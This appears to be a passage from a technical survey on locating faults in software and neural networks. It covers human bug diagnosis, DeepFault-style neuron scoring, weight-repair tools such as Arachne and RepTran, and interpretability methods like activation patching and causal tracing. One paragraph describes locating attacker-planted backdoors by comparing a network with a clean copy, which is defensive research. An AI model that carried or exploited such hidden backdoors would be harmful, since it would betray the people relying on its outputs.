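Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017), in *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, avoided this problem by reviewing every repair by hand. They hired eleven professional software engineers and one researcher to work on 27 real bugs in find and grep, Unix tools of 17,000 and 19,000 lines. For each bug, the participants received a short report, the source code and a failing test. They had to name the pieces of code needed to explain the bug, describe its cause and write a patch.

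On average, about ten of the twelve participants gave essentially the same diagnosis of a bug. For most bugs, more than three quarters of them independently named the same piece of code as relevant. They agreed less about other locations. For the middle half of the bugs, between half and two thirds of them named the same second location, and between a third and a half named the same third. A typical diagnosis mentioned ten statements, usually in three or four separate stretches of code, often in different functions or files. The questionnaire asked for three to five places, which may have encouraged longer lists, but pointing to one line would hardly have explained many of these bugs.

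In one case, a user asked `find` for files less than two days old by typing "-2", but it listed files exactly two days old. One function reads the minus sign and moves a marker past it. The program calls this function twice on the same text, so the second call starts at the 2 and misses the minus sign, and the program treats the request as "exactly two days". The joint diagnosis lists the line that moves the marker, both calls, and the line that classifies the request.

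The original developer changed none of the lines that the professionals used to explain the bug. The fix adds one line that saves the marker's starting position and another that restores it before the second call. Böhme and colleagues list three other repairs as correct, including passing a copy of the marker to the first call and moving the marker back one step afterwards. A benchmark that takes the location from the original fix would miss all the lines in the professionals' explanations.

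The participants differed much more over how to repair the bugs than over what caused them. For 18 of the 27 bugs, at least one correct repair worked on a different principle from the original repair. For example, one person might prevent a crash by initializing a variable, and another by checking for an empty value before using it. Only 69% of the 290 submitted patches changed any statement in the joint diagnosis.

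Böhme and colleagues studied only twelve people and two C programs, and they don't claim that their results hold for all software. But their finding fits what Shi and colleagues saw in agents, and it suggests that a bug's explanation varies less than the location of its fix.

### What a correct location is worth

Shi and colleagues also tested how much it helps to know the right place. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna the files that the reference fix changed, or the exact functions and other named pieces of code. In other attempts they gave it a description of the bug's cause, which left out the location and the remedy, or the description together with the exact pieces of code. They used four sets of tasks, and these are the percentages that the model repaired:

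| Tasks | No help | Files | Exact code | Cause | Exact code and cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.4 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| The same, without location clues in the bug reports | 68.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 75.4 | 81.4 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (reports with images) | 33.3 | 34.6 | 35.2 | 40.0 | 42.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro (larger bugs) | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.9 |

Correct locations alone raised success by 0.8 to 4.6 percentage points. A description of the cause raised it by 2.7 to 7.0 points, and helped more than the exact code in every set except SWE-bench Pro. Shi and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, so the smallest differences may be chance. A model also wrote the descriptions after seeing the reference fix, and a good description of a cause can hint at the fix without stating it.

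Telling agents where the bug is adds little, partly because they usually find the right file anyway. In the main experiment, the three models opened a file from the reference fix in 89–99% of attempts without help. The localization tools' lists, which were often wrong, slightly lowered success in 17 of 18 comparisons, though none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Correct locations mainly saved effort, reducing the text GPT-5.6 Luna processed by 11–39%.

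On harder bugs, knowing the location can help very little. *SoK* (2026), a study of bugs in operating-system kernels, selected 80 whose first fix developers later had to revise. Models that were given the exact file to change fixed none of them, and models that were given the exact function fixed two.

### What remains of the contrast with networks

Software bugs, like failures in neural networks, can therefore have several possible repairs and no single part that is plainly wrong. But a software bug usually has few possible locations. The successful repairs that Shi and colleagues compared were mostly in the same files, and half of the patches in Böhme and colleagues' study changed three lines or fewer.

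People can also read those lines and judge a repair by more than its test results. Two researchers from Böhme and colleagues' study reviewed the 290 patches in about two days. Although 97% of the patches passed the failing test, the reviewers accepted only 63% and gave a reason for rejecting each of the other 108. Sixty patches broke something that had worked before, 22 fixed only part of the bug, and 19 treated the symptom. The other seven changed something the developer should have left alone, such as a third-party library. An engineer who has edited a neural network's weights can rerun the tests but can't read the weights, and so has little basis for judging whether the edit fixed the cause or only treated a symptom.

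## What happens when the same scores are applied to neurons?

Tarantula, Ochiai and DStar can be applied to a neural network by scoring neurons instead of lines. Eniser and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to try this. Their tool, DeepFault, ranks the neurons of an image classifier by how closely their activity correlates with misclassified images. The top-ranked neurons had a strong effect on the network's answers, but it is doubtful that they are faulty.

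### From lines that run to neurons that fire

A line of code either runs in a test or doesn't, whereas a neuron produces a number, its activation, for every input. DeepFault therefore counts a neuron as active on an image if its activation is above a threshold, and as inactive otherwise. An image that the network classifies correctly is treated as a passing test, and a misclassified image as a failing one. Each neuron then gets the same four counts as a line of code. For example, *ef* is the number of misclassified images on which the neuron was active.

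Eniser and colleagues put the counts into the usual formulas, but use the power 3 in DStar instead of 2. They analyse each class of image, such as pictures of a 7, separately because images of the same class tend to activate similar neurons. DeepFault then sorts the neurons by score and selects the top *k*. If two neurons tie, it ranks the one closer to the output higher, on the grounds that later layers learn more meaningful representations.

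The ranking covers only the hidden layers. The input neurons hold the pixels, so Eniser and colleagues treat them as correct by construction. They leave out the output neurons because these only combine the values they receive. But training also sets the weights that lead into the output layer, and DeepFault could not report a fault in those weights.

Since nobody can judge a neuron by reading it, Eniser and colleagues needed another way to check the ranking. They took images that the network classified correctly and altered them to excite the top-ranked neurons. For each pixel, the tool calculates how fast each selected neuron's activation *a* would rise if the pixel's value increased. It averages these rates over the selected neurons and changes the pixel in proportion:

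new pixel = old pixel + step size × average of ∂*a*/∂pixel

This procedure, gradient ascent, resembles training, but it changes the image instead of the weights and raises a quantity instead of lowering one. No pixel may change by more than 10% of its range, so the altered image still looks much like the original. The reasoning is that if the selected neurons compute something wrong, exciting them should spread the wrong information through the network and lead to a wrong answer.

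### Exciting the suspicious neurons

Eniser and colleagues tested DeepFault on six small networks. Three classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with 95–97% accuracy. The other three classified small colour photographs of things like birds and cars from the CIFAR-10 collection, with 70–76% accuracy. For each network and formula, they altered 100 correctly classified images, ten per class, to excite the suspicious neurons. For comparison, they altered 500 images to excite randomly chosen neurons, which they spread over the layers in much the same way as the suspicious ones.

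These are the shares of altered images that four of the networks still classified correctly:

| Network | Neurons excited | Tarantula | Ochiai | DStar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| MNIST 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| MNIST 3 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR 1 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The networks classified all the original images correctly. On the first MNIST network, changing the images to excite the neuron that Ochiai ranked highest caused errors on 84% of them, about twice as many as exciting a random neuron. Tarantula and Ochiai did significantly better than random selection on all six networks. DStar did so only on the MNIST networks, and on CIFAR-10 the neurons it selected often caused fewer errors than random ones.

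Exciting Tarantula's top ten neurons instead of only the top one lowered accuracy on the first MNIST network only slightly, from 0.26 to 0.23. With ten random neurons instead of one, accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.75, probably because their effects on the pixels partly cancelled out. The activations of suspicious neurons tended to rise together. MNIST images altered to excite only Tarantula's top neuron also raised the activations of 78% of its top ten, and 90% with Ochiai. Such neurons resemble the lines in an ambiguity group, which can't be distinguished using test results.

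The size of the changes might explain part of the effect on CIFAR-10, where Tarantula's images differed from the originals by about a third more than the random ones did. It doesn't explain Ochiai's results, because Ochiai's images differed slightly less than the random ones did.

The formulas also placed the suspicious neurons in different layers. On the third CIFAR-10 network, DStar placed most of them in the early layers, whereas Tarantula tended to place them in later ones. In software, by contrast, Pearson and colleagues found that the choice of formula made little difference. Eniser and colleagues prefer Tarantula because exciting the neurons it selected caused more errors. They attribute this to the greater influence that neurons in later layers have on the final decision. But that influence is a reason to expect errors from exciting any neuron in a later layer, including one that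 is not faulty.

### How the threshold decides the score

Eniser and colleagues don't report the threshold they used, although it can completely change a neuron's score. Suppose that a network misclassifies four of ten images. On these four, one of its neurons has activations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. On the six correctly classified images, the activations are 0.6, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Four different thresholds give these scores:

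| Threshold | Active on failing images | Active on passing images | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

With a threshold of 0, the neuron has the same counts as line B in the earlier example of a program with ten tests. That line ran in every test, so its coverage gave no information about the fault. With a threshold of 0.7, the neuron has the same counts as line C, which Tarantula ranked first. The score doesn't steadily rise or fall as the threshold increases. The neuron is most suspicious at a threshold of 0.7 under Tarantula and 0.25 under Ochiai.

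There may be no right threshold, because rescaling the weights can change a neuron's score without changing any of the network's outputs. Suppose an engineer multiplies a neuron's bias and all the weights leading into it by 10, and divides all the weights leading out of it by 10. If the network uses ReLU, the neuron's activation becomes ten times as large, but the next layer receives exactly what it received before. This also holds for leaky ReLU, the variant that Eniser and colleagues used, which shrinks negative numbers instead of turning them into zero. The network therefore gives the same answer for every possible image. But the neuron in the example now has activations between 1 and 9, so it is above the 0.7 threshold on all ten images, and its Tarantula score drops from 1.00 to 0.50.

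This matters in practice because activation values vary between networks. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) notes that the values of individual neurons can differ substantially even between networks with the same architecture, the same training data and similar accuracy. Its method replaces the single cut-off with a histogram, which records how many activations fall into each range. The histogram keeps more information, but the method uses it to compare successive versions of a network, not to rank its neurons.

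A threshold of zero avoids the rescaling problem, since multiplying a positive number by 10 leaves it positive. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, criticise DeepFault for needing an arbitrary threshold and use zero instead. With ReLU, a zero threshold has a clear meaning, because a neuron at zero passes nothing to the next layer. The disadvantage is that an activation of 0.01 counts as much as one of 9.

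Software has a version of this problem too. *SemLoc* (2026) points out that a wrong operator or constant, like the plus sign in the tile program, often changes only the computed values and not which lines run. The paper's tool, also called SemLoc, uses a language model to propose properties that the values should have, then counts the tests in which the program violates each one. For the tile program, a suitable property would be that the area equals the width times the length. With a room of 2 by 3 metres, the program violates this property but still gives the right number of packs, so even a correct property doesn't separate failing tests from passing ones perfectly. The property does follow from the definition of area, though. A threshold on a neuron also sorts values into two groups, but nobody has a comparable reason to think that the neuron should stay below 0.5.

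Researchers can also score neurons without classifying each one as active or inactive. *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (2025) looks for "buggy neurons" in language models that write code. It multiplies a neuron's activation by its gradient, which indicates how much changing the neuron would help correct the wrong output. If the activation were rescaled to be ten times larger, the gradient would be ten times smaller, so the score would stay the same. The score also relates directly to the failure, whereas a coverage count only records that a neuron was active when the failure happened. But the paper warns that numerical instability makes scores from different layers hard to compare, which is a problem when ranking neurons across the whole model.

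### Influence and defects

Even with an ideal threshold, coverage would mean something different in a network. If a line of code didn't run, it can't have caused the failure. But a network computes every neuron for every input, and a neuron can cause an error by staying inactive. For example, a neuron might help the network recognise a 9 by responding to the closed loop at the top. If it stays at zero on some untidy nines, the network may misclassify them as fours. Because the neuron is then inactive in every failing test, all three formulas give it zero, the lowest possible score. This is like the missing check for negative measurements in the tile program, except that here the faulty part exists and is scored as least suspicious.

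It is just as easy to blame a neuron that works correctly. Suppose that most of the sevens a network misreads look like ones. A neuron that responds to a single vertical stroke will be active on many of these sevens and inactive on most of the others, so DeepFault gives it a high score when analysing the sevens. If the tool then alters a clear 7 to excite this neuron, the network may well classify it as a 1. The high score and the error would both suggest that the neuron is faulty, although it detects vertical strokes correctly. The results that Eniser and colleagues report are what one would expect if many of their suspicious neurons were of this kind, and their experiment does not rule this out.

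In the tile program, forcing the variable "area" to 50 would produce the wrong number of packs even after a programmer had corrected line 1. This would show that the answer depends on the area, but it wouldn't show that the corrected line was faulty. Mutation-based localization accounts for this, since MUSE gives credit only for changes that make failing tests pass. Eniser and colleagues changed the images instead of the network, but they started only with images that the network got right and counted new errors. They didn't check whether any change to the suspicious neurons would fix the network's original errors.

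The random neurons used for comparison came from a similar mix of layers, so depth alone can't explain why the suspicious ones caused more errors. The Tarantula and Ochiai scores evidently contain information about which neurons can push the network towards a wrong answer. To show that these neurons were defective, Eniser and colleagues would have had to compare them with equally influential neurons with low scores, or repair them and see whether the original errors disappeared. They leave repair to future work.

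DeepFault also responds to the objection that no single neuron is responsible for a network's errors by selecting a set of neurons. The paper describes these neurons as "undertrained", meaning that training has not adjusted their weights well enough, and as having only "a degree of responsibility" for the errors. This seems a reasonable answer, but the tool still scores each neuron separately and takes the top *k*, which isn't the same as finding neurons that cause errors in combination. The evidence that the neurons are undertrained also comes from the same altered images, and a well-trained neuron with a lot of influence would pass this test too.

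A defect is easier to find when someone has a sound copy of the network. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) uses such a copy to locate backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker has put into a model. The method compares the attacked network with the version from before the attack, ranks the layers by suspicion, and then ranks the neurons within the most suspicious layers. In an illustrative case with a backdoor that affects pictures of tench and goldfish, it narrows the search to one filter in one layer and identifies a single weight as a candidate for repair. The clean copy shows what each weight was before the attack, but no such copy exists for an ordinary error that arose in training.

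### From single neurons to paths

Hashemifar and colleagues think that DeepFault is wrong to examine neurons one at a time, since a problem in one neuron passes to others in later layers. Their method, NP-SBFL, looks for suspicious paths through the network. It first uses layer-wise relevance propagation to identify which neurons mattered for each answer. This technique distributes the network's score for its answer backwards, layer by layer, keeping the total the same in every layer. If a neuron has a relevance of 6, and two neurons in the previous layer contributed 2 and 1 to its input, they receive 4 and 2.

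In each layer, NP-SBFL keeps the smallest group of neurons that together hold more than 70% of the total relevance. It counts how often each of these critical neurons is active or inactive in passing and failing tests, then scores the neuron with Tarantula, Ochiai or Barinel. Barinel is the share of failing tests among those that activate the neuron. The top *k* neurons in each layer form the suspicious path. To excite the path, NP-SBFL works through the layers in order, raising the activations in one layer while trying to keep those in earlier layers high. Hashemifar and colleagues call this multi-stage gradient ascent.

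Filtering by relevance has a clear advantage over DeepFault because it removes neurons that were active but contributed little to the answer. But it also selects neurons for their influence before scoring begins, which makes it even harder to tell a defective neuron from an important one.

Hashemifar and colleagues also retested DeepFault on networks with the same numbers of layers and neurons, and got weaker results. On the first MNIST network, exciting the top neuron reduced accuracy to 38% with Tarantula and 54% with Ochiai, compared with 26% and 16% in the original study, so the ranking of the two formulas reversed. Among other differences, Hashemifar and colleagues altered all 9,631 correctly classified test images for this network instead of 100, and used ordinary ReLU. They did not test random neurons, so there is no way to know whether Ochiai's top neuron reduced accuracy more than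 a random one would have. In the original study, random neurons reduced accuracy to 59%.

The path method usually caused more errors than DeepFault. With Tarantula and the largest number of neurons, accuracy fell to 34% on the first MNIST network, compared with 57% for DeepFault, and to 31% on the third CIFAR-10 network, compared with 86%. However, the path method also changed the images more. With ten neurons per layer, its MNIST images differed from the originals more than twice as much as DeepFault's. Larger changes are likely to cause more errors whichever neurons they excite.

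Hashemifar and colleagues' main result is a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault. This rate measures how often the suspicious path was active when the network misclassified an altered image, averaged over the six networks and three values of *k*. It is not the share of known faults that the method found, because the networks had no known faults. An image counts as activating the path if it activates one of the top-ranked neurons in every layer, which is easy when *k* is large. The third MNIST network has only 20 neurons per layer, so with *k* = 10 the path includes half of them. With *k* = 10, every method reached at least 99.9% on all three MNIST networks.

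Two cases show that this rate has little to do with finding faults. On the third CIFAR-10 network, DeepFault with Ochiai scored 100% because the path was active in every error. But the network still classified more than 99% of the altered images correctly, so exciting the path had almost no effect. The path method with Ochiai had the opposite result on the MNIST networks when the path contained one neuron per layer. The networks misclassified between 53% and 67% of the images altered to excite the path, but the path was active in fewer than 2% of these errors. With Tarantula at the same setting, it was active in between 70% and 94% of errors, so whether the path seems to matter depends on the formula.

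Hashemifar and colleagues also found that their path method and DeepFault selected many of the same neurons in fully connected networks, where every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, but far fewer in convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image. They attribute this to the path method measuring each neuron's contribution to errors more accurately. The disagreement could equally mean that neither ranking identifies a definite location. They also acknowledge that exciting neurons gives unreliable results in a poorly trained network, which is a problem for a method meant to find poorly trained neurons.

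### Scores for pixels and places

The same formulas work better when the parts really can be on or off. Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019) applied them to the pixels of an image in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks Using Spectrum-Based Fault Localization*. Their tool, Protozoa (developed further as DeepCover), makes many copies of an image, each with a random selection of pixels masked by a background colour. A copy counts as a passing test if the network gives it the same label as the original, and as a failing test if the label changes. The tool adjusts the number of masked pixels as it goes so that neither kind of test becomes too rare.

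The tool counts how often each pixel was visible and how often it was masked in each of the two groups, then ranks the pixels by importance using Tarantula, Ochiai or another formula. Starting from a blank image, it restores pixels in that order until the network gives the original label again. For most images, about 10% of the pixels are enough. The resulting set is sufficient because the tool has tested it, but it may not be the smallest possible, since a pixel restored early can become unnecessary later.

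There is no threshold to choose here, since a pixel is either masked or not. The masks are also random, so neighbouring pixels that usually have similar colours will often be in different states. With neurons, DeepFault has to use whatever combinations of activity the test images produce. But Sun and colleagues are not looking for defects, and their method works the same way whether the network's label is right or wrong. If a network misreads a stop sign, the top-ranked pixels might all belong to a sticker on the sign. This would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show which weights make the network respond to stickers.

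In *VoxelSBFL*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) applied the scores to places in a robot's surroundings. They studied four models that turn camera images and instructions such as "pick up the apple" into movements. They divided the space around the robot into small cubes, called voxels, and counted a voxel as covered if the tip of the robot's arm passed through it. They compared 34 formulas using 96,000 simulated attempts to pick up objects.

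Unlike the two studies of neurons, this one tested whether the scores could predict failures in attempts that were not used to calculate them. When a failed attempt was paired with a successful one, the best formulas gave the failed attempt the higher score about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best alternative measure, based on how unsteadily the robot moved, achieved about 66%. The predictions were worse when Kanwal and colleagues used scores from picking up objects to judge a different task, moving one object near another. Voxel size also affected which formulas did best, so choosing it causes some of the same trouble as choosing a threshold.

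A suspicious voxel is a place where the robot tends to fail, but the cause may be a bad movement several seconds earlier. Kanwal and colleagues suggest that developers could still use the scores to repair the model by collecting successful demonstrations in the suspicious regions and training it on them. That could correct the failures without anyone locating faulty neurons or weights.

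## Can interventions show which weights or neurons are responsible?

Eniser and colleagues showed that exciting suspicious neurons causes new errors, but not that changing those neurons makes the old errors disappear, which Zeller's test for a cause requires. Software engineers have tried this by searching for better values for a few suspicious weights. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained models, instead remove activations or copy them from one run into another. Both kinds of intervention give better evidence than a correlation, but the parts they identify are often not where the problem began.

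### Searching for weights to change

Arachne, the repair tool by Sohn and colleagues, first chooses a handful of weights and then searches for new values for them. Its first version considers only the weights leading into the output layer. Using the misclassified images, it gives each weight two scores:

gradient loss = ∂*C*/∂*w*

forward impact = *a* × *w*

The gradient loss is the same rate that training uses to adjust each weight. The forward impact is the weight's current contribution to the output, calculated by multiplying the weight by the activation *a* of the neuron it comes from. For example, a weight of 0.5 leading from a neuron with an activation of 2 has a forward impact of 1. Sohn and colleagues look for weights that score high on both measures, because a weight can strongly influence an answer without being responsible for the error.

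Arachne doesn't add the two scores together. It takes the weights with the largest gradient loss, 20 for each misclassified image, and keeps every weight that no other weight beats on both scores. This set is known as the Pareto front. Here is an example with four weights:

| Weight | Gradient loss | Forward impact | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | Yes |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | No, B is higher on both |
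| D | 0.1 | 0.9 | Yes |

The tool then tries out 100 sets of new values for the chosen weights. In each round, every set moves towards the best values it has had so far and the best that any set has had. Arachne judges a set of values by the formula

(errors corrected + 1) / (cost on the errors + 1) + (images still correct + 1) / (cost on the correct images + 1)

so it rewards both fixing errors and preserving correct answers. The search stops after 100 rounds, or after ten rounds without improvement.

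Unlike DeepFault, Arachne needs no threshold for when a neuron counts as active, but it has a similar limitation. In the last layer, the gradient loss also contains the neuron's activation as a factor, so if that activation is zero, all the neuron's outgoing weights score zero on both measures. Arachne would therefore miss a neuron that causes an error by staying inactive, like the one that should have responded to the loop of a 9.

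### What the repairs show

Sohn and colleagues first tested Arachne on networks whose training they had cut short. They ran the tool 30 times per network, each time to correct one misclassified image. It succeeded in 63% of runs on traffic signs, 37% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. When they chose weights by gradient loss alone, the search corrected the image in 33% of runs on traffic signs and 23% on CIFAR-10. It never succeeded when they chose weights at random.

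This comparison probably favors Arachne, because the two alternatives were given only as many weights as there were images to correct, in this case one, whereas a Pareto front can contain several. Better evidence is that Arachne tends to select the same weights for the same kind of error. When Sohn and colleagues gave it five images of cats that the CIFAR-10 network had mistaken for dogs, it selected about five weights per run. Over 30 runs with different cats, it selected 86 different weights, compared with the 163 it would have selected if no two runs had overlapped. When the five errors were of mixed types, it selected 145.

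It is less clear that those weights were at fault. The repairs for misclassified cats corrected an average of 106 test images but caused 98 others to be misclassified. Most of the corrected images were cats, and about half of the newly misclassified ones were dogs. Arachne had evidently found weights that control the boundary between cats and dogs, and moved it. Sohn and colleagues similarly describe a repair as a shift in the network's priorities, not as learning. The equivalent in the tile program would be a workaround that corrects the number of packs for some rooms but makes it wrong for others.

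Restricting changes to the last layer makes workarounds more likely. Sohn and colleagues chose this restriction because changes in earlier layers tend to affect more of the network's answers. But if a hidden neuron responds to cats' ears as though they were dogs' ears, a tool that changes only the last layer can reduce that neuron's influence but can't correct what the neuron detects.

The revised version of Arachne extends the scoring to weights in every layer. It scores each weight separately on misclassified and correctly classified images, then divides the first score by one plus the second. This favours weights that matter mainly when the network is wrong, much as Ochiai favours lines that run mainly in failing tests.

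Sohn and colleagues tested the new scores on the deliberately damaged weights described earlier. On traffic signs, the new scores and gradient loss alone were both practically perfect. On Fashion-MNIST, the new scores ranked the damaged weight above 99.45% of the others on average, compared with 92.37% for gradient loss alone and about half for a random order. But the Fashion-MNIST network has about 79,400 weights, so on average more than 400 undamaged weights still ranked above the damaged one, and Arachne typically changes only about eight. The test also favors any method that uses gradients, because the researchers damaged only influential weights.

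For errors that arose naturally, they gave each method the same number of weights, between 8 and 14. The table shows the percentage of the given errors that the search corrected, followed by the percentage of previously correct images that it broke:

| Images | Arachne's choice | Gradient loss only | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 8.7 / 0.7 | 9.5 / 0.8 | 5.4 / 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.8 / 3.1 | 13.6 / 5.9 | 1.7 / 0.1 |
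| Traffic signs | 13.0 / 0.7 | 10.7 / 0.8 | 0.9 / 0.0 |

When the number of weights is equal, Arachne's choice no longer corrects the most errors in every case, but it does less damage than choosing by the gradient alone. On Fashion-MNIST, changing eight random weights corrected more than half as many errors as changing Arachne's eight. Arachne does much better when all the errors are of one kind. Across five networks and their three most frequent kinds of error, its repairs removed 61.3% of such errors in images not used for the repairs.

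A newer study suggests why a successful repair doesn't identify the responsible weights. In *REPTRAN*, Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) tested Arachne on a vision transformer, an image classifier with the same basic architecture as a language model. They collected 18 groups of errors, such as images of one class mistaken for another, and changed only weights in the last of the network's 12 blocks. Arachne picked 11 weights on average and corrected 17.1% of the errors in new images, while changing 11 random weights corrected 0.5%. Their own tool, RepTran, also considers how strongly each neuron responds to the misclassified images and how its variability differs between right and wrong answers. It changed 472 weights and corrected 74.7% of the errors, while changing 472 random weights corrected 8.3%.

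Most of RepTran's advantage disappeared when Ishimoto and colleagues used Arachne's scores to select the same number of weights. With 236 or more weights, the two tools did not differ significantly in how many errors they corrected, though each group contained only 8 to 42 test images, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed. Yet the tools mostly selected different weights. The median overlap was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means that two sets of the same size share less than a quarter of their members. The choice of weights clearly matters, but several very different choices work. The scores seem to find weights that can correct an error, which aren't necessarily the ones that produced it.

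### Comparing with an earlier version of the network

When a program stops working, a developer often compares it with the last version that worked. Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022), in *NEURECOVER*, do something similar with a network's training history. Their tool, NeuRecover, compares the final network with a copy saved one pass through the training data earlier. It looks for images that the earlier copy classified correctly and the final network gets wrong, and for images where the opposite happened. NeuRecover then selects weights that

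- changed a lot between the two copies,
- have a high gradient loss and a high forward impact on the images that went wrong, and
- do not have both on the images that improved.

NeuRecover searches for new values for the weights it selects in the same way as Arachne's first version, but it considers all the fully connected layers. Tokui and colleagues report that NeuRecover often broke less than a quarter as many correct answers as Arachne did, and in some cases a tenth as many.

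The training history provides an earlier value for each weight from when the network got the image right, which the trained network alone does not. But nobody intended that value either. The earlier copy was wrong about other images, and one more pass through the data may have changed its answer for a borderline image for no particular reason. If the network has made an error throughout its training, there is also no correct earlier copy to compare it with.

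### Removing a part and restoring it

Arachne and NeuRecover intervene by changing weights permanently. Interpretability researchers more often leave the weights alone and change activations during a single run.

Ablation means removing a component to see what changes. Researchers usually set its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. The average is often better, because a value of zero may be unusual enough to disturb later layers in ways unrelated to the component's normal role. An ablation can also remove only part of what a component does. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes an ablation of attention heads, the units that select which earlier words to take information from. An ablated head still takes information from the text, but equally from every word so far instead of selecting among them.

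Activation patching restores a component instead of removing it. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on a clean input that gives the right answer, and save the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted input that gives a different answer.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but replace one component's activation with the saved one, and measure how much of the right answer returns.

If ablating a component removes an answer, the model needed that component under those conditions. If patching it brings the answer back, restoring that component was enough. The two results can disagree, as the earlier example of a neuron that needs an input above 1 shows. Suppose two earlier neurons feed into it, and corrupting the input sets both to zero:

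| Each earlier neuron adds | Ablate one of them | Restore only one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | The neuron switches off | The neuron stays off |
| 1.2 | The neuron stays on | The neuron switches on |

With 0.8, ablation makes each earlier neuron look essential, while patching makes each look irrelevant. With 1.2, the results are reversed. Neither method is mistaken, but a researcher who uses only one could draw the wrong conclusion about which neurons are responsible.

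### Tracing the answer "Seattle"

The best-known use of patching is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues developed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find where a language model recalls a fact. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". In the clean run, they save the model's internal vector for every token at every layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer processes them. The noise obscures which building the sentence is about, so "Seattle" becomes less likely.

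They then repeat the corrupted run many times. Each time, they restore the clean vector for one token at one layer and let the model compute the rest as usual. Two differences in probability summarise the result:

total effect = *P*(Seattle, clean) − *P*(Seattle, corrupted)

indirect effect = *P*(Seattle, corrupted with one vector restored) − *P*(Seattle, corrupted)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.90 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted one. The total effect is then 0.80. If restoring the vector for the last token of "Needle" at layer 15 raises the probability to 0.60, the indirect effect of that vector is 0.50. If restoring the vector for "downtown" at the same layer raises it only to 0.12, its indirect effect is 0.02. Repeating this for every token and layer produces a map of where restoring the lost information raises the probability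 of "Seattle".

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector recovered up to 8.7 points, almost half, with the largest recovery at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name. Restoring vectors in the last layers, just before the answer, also had a large effect, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them.

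Restoring a whole vector gives only a coarse location. In GPT-2 XL, the vector has 1,600 numbers, which sum the contributions of every layer up to that point. Meng and colleagues therefore also restored the contributions of neurons and attention separately. On the last token of the subject, restoring the neurons' contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention.

They also tested whether the neurons there process the information or just pass it along. They restored a vector while holding the neurons' later contributions for the same token at their corrupted values. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring them in higher layers still did. Holding attention fixed in the same way made no comparable difference. This is good evidence that neurons in the middle layers do something necessary with the subject's name, but it doesn't establish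 whether an engineer should edit the fact there.

Causal tracing works the same way for wrong answers. If the model placed the Space Needle in Portland, a researcher could measure the probability of "Portland" instead and map where the model recalls it, but the map would not show that the recall is faulty.

### Relays and backups

Restoring an activation can correct the output even if the component only passed on a result. If a programmer pauses the original tile program before line 3 and sets "packs" to 2, the output for the room of 3 by 4 metres is correct. By the logic of patching, line 3 has the largest possible effect, although it only prints what line 2 calculated. Setting "area" to 12 before line 2 works equally well. Here the programmer can continue back to line 1, because it is obvious what the area should be.

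A clean run and a corrupted run use the same weights. Comparing them shows how information about the input travels through the network, but it can't directly show that a weight has a bad value, because the value is the same in both runs. Delta debugging has the same limit when Zeller applies it to program states.

Ablation has a different problem, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) described in *The Hydra Effect*. When they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This surprised them because it happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might be expected to create backups. They also found that some late layers normally lower the probability of the most likely word. If an ablation leaves such a layer with less to suppress, it may suppress less, which would look like compensation even though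 the layer contains no backup.

Researchers call it self-repair when the rest of a model compensates for a part that has been removed. Suppose an attention head directly adds 2 points to the model's score for the right word. Without self-repair, removing that contribution should lower the score by 2. If the score falls by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up the other 1.5. A researcher who looked only at the final score would conclude that the head contributes a quarter of what it does.

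*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual attention heads, first in Pythia-1B, a small language model, using a million tokens of its training data. It then examined other models, focusing on the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. Self-repair was incomplete but occurred across model sizes and families, particularly for heads in later layers. In Pythia-1B it occurred even for heads in the last layer, which are followed only by the final rescaling and the conversion into word scores. At least part of the compensation must therefore come from something as simple as rescaling.

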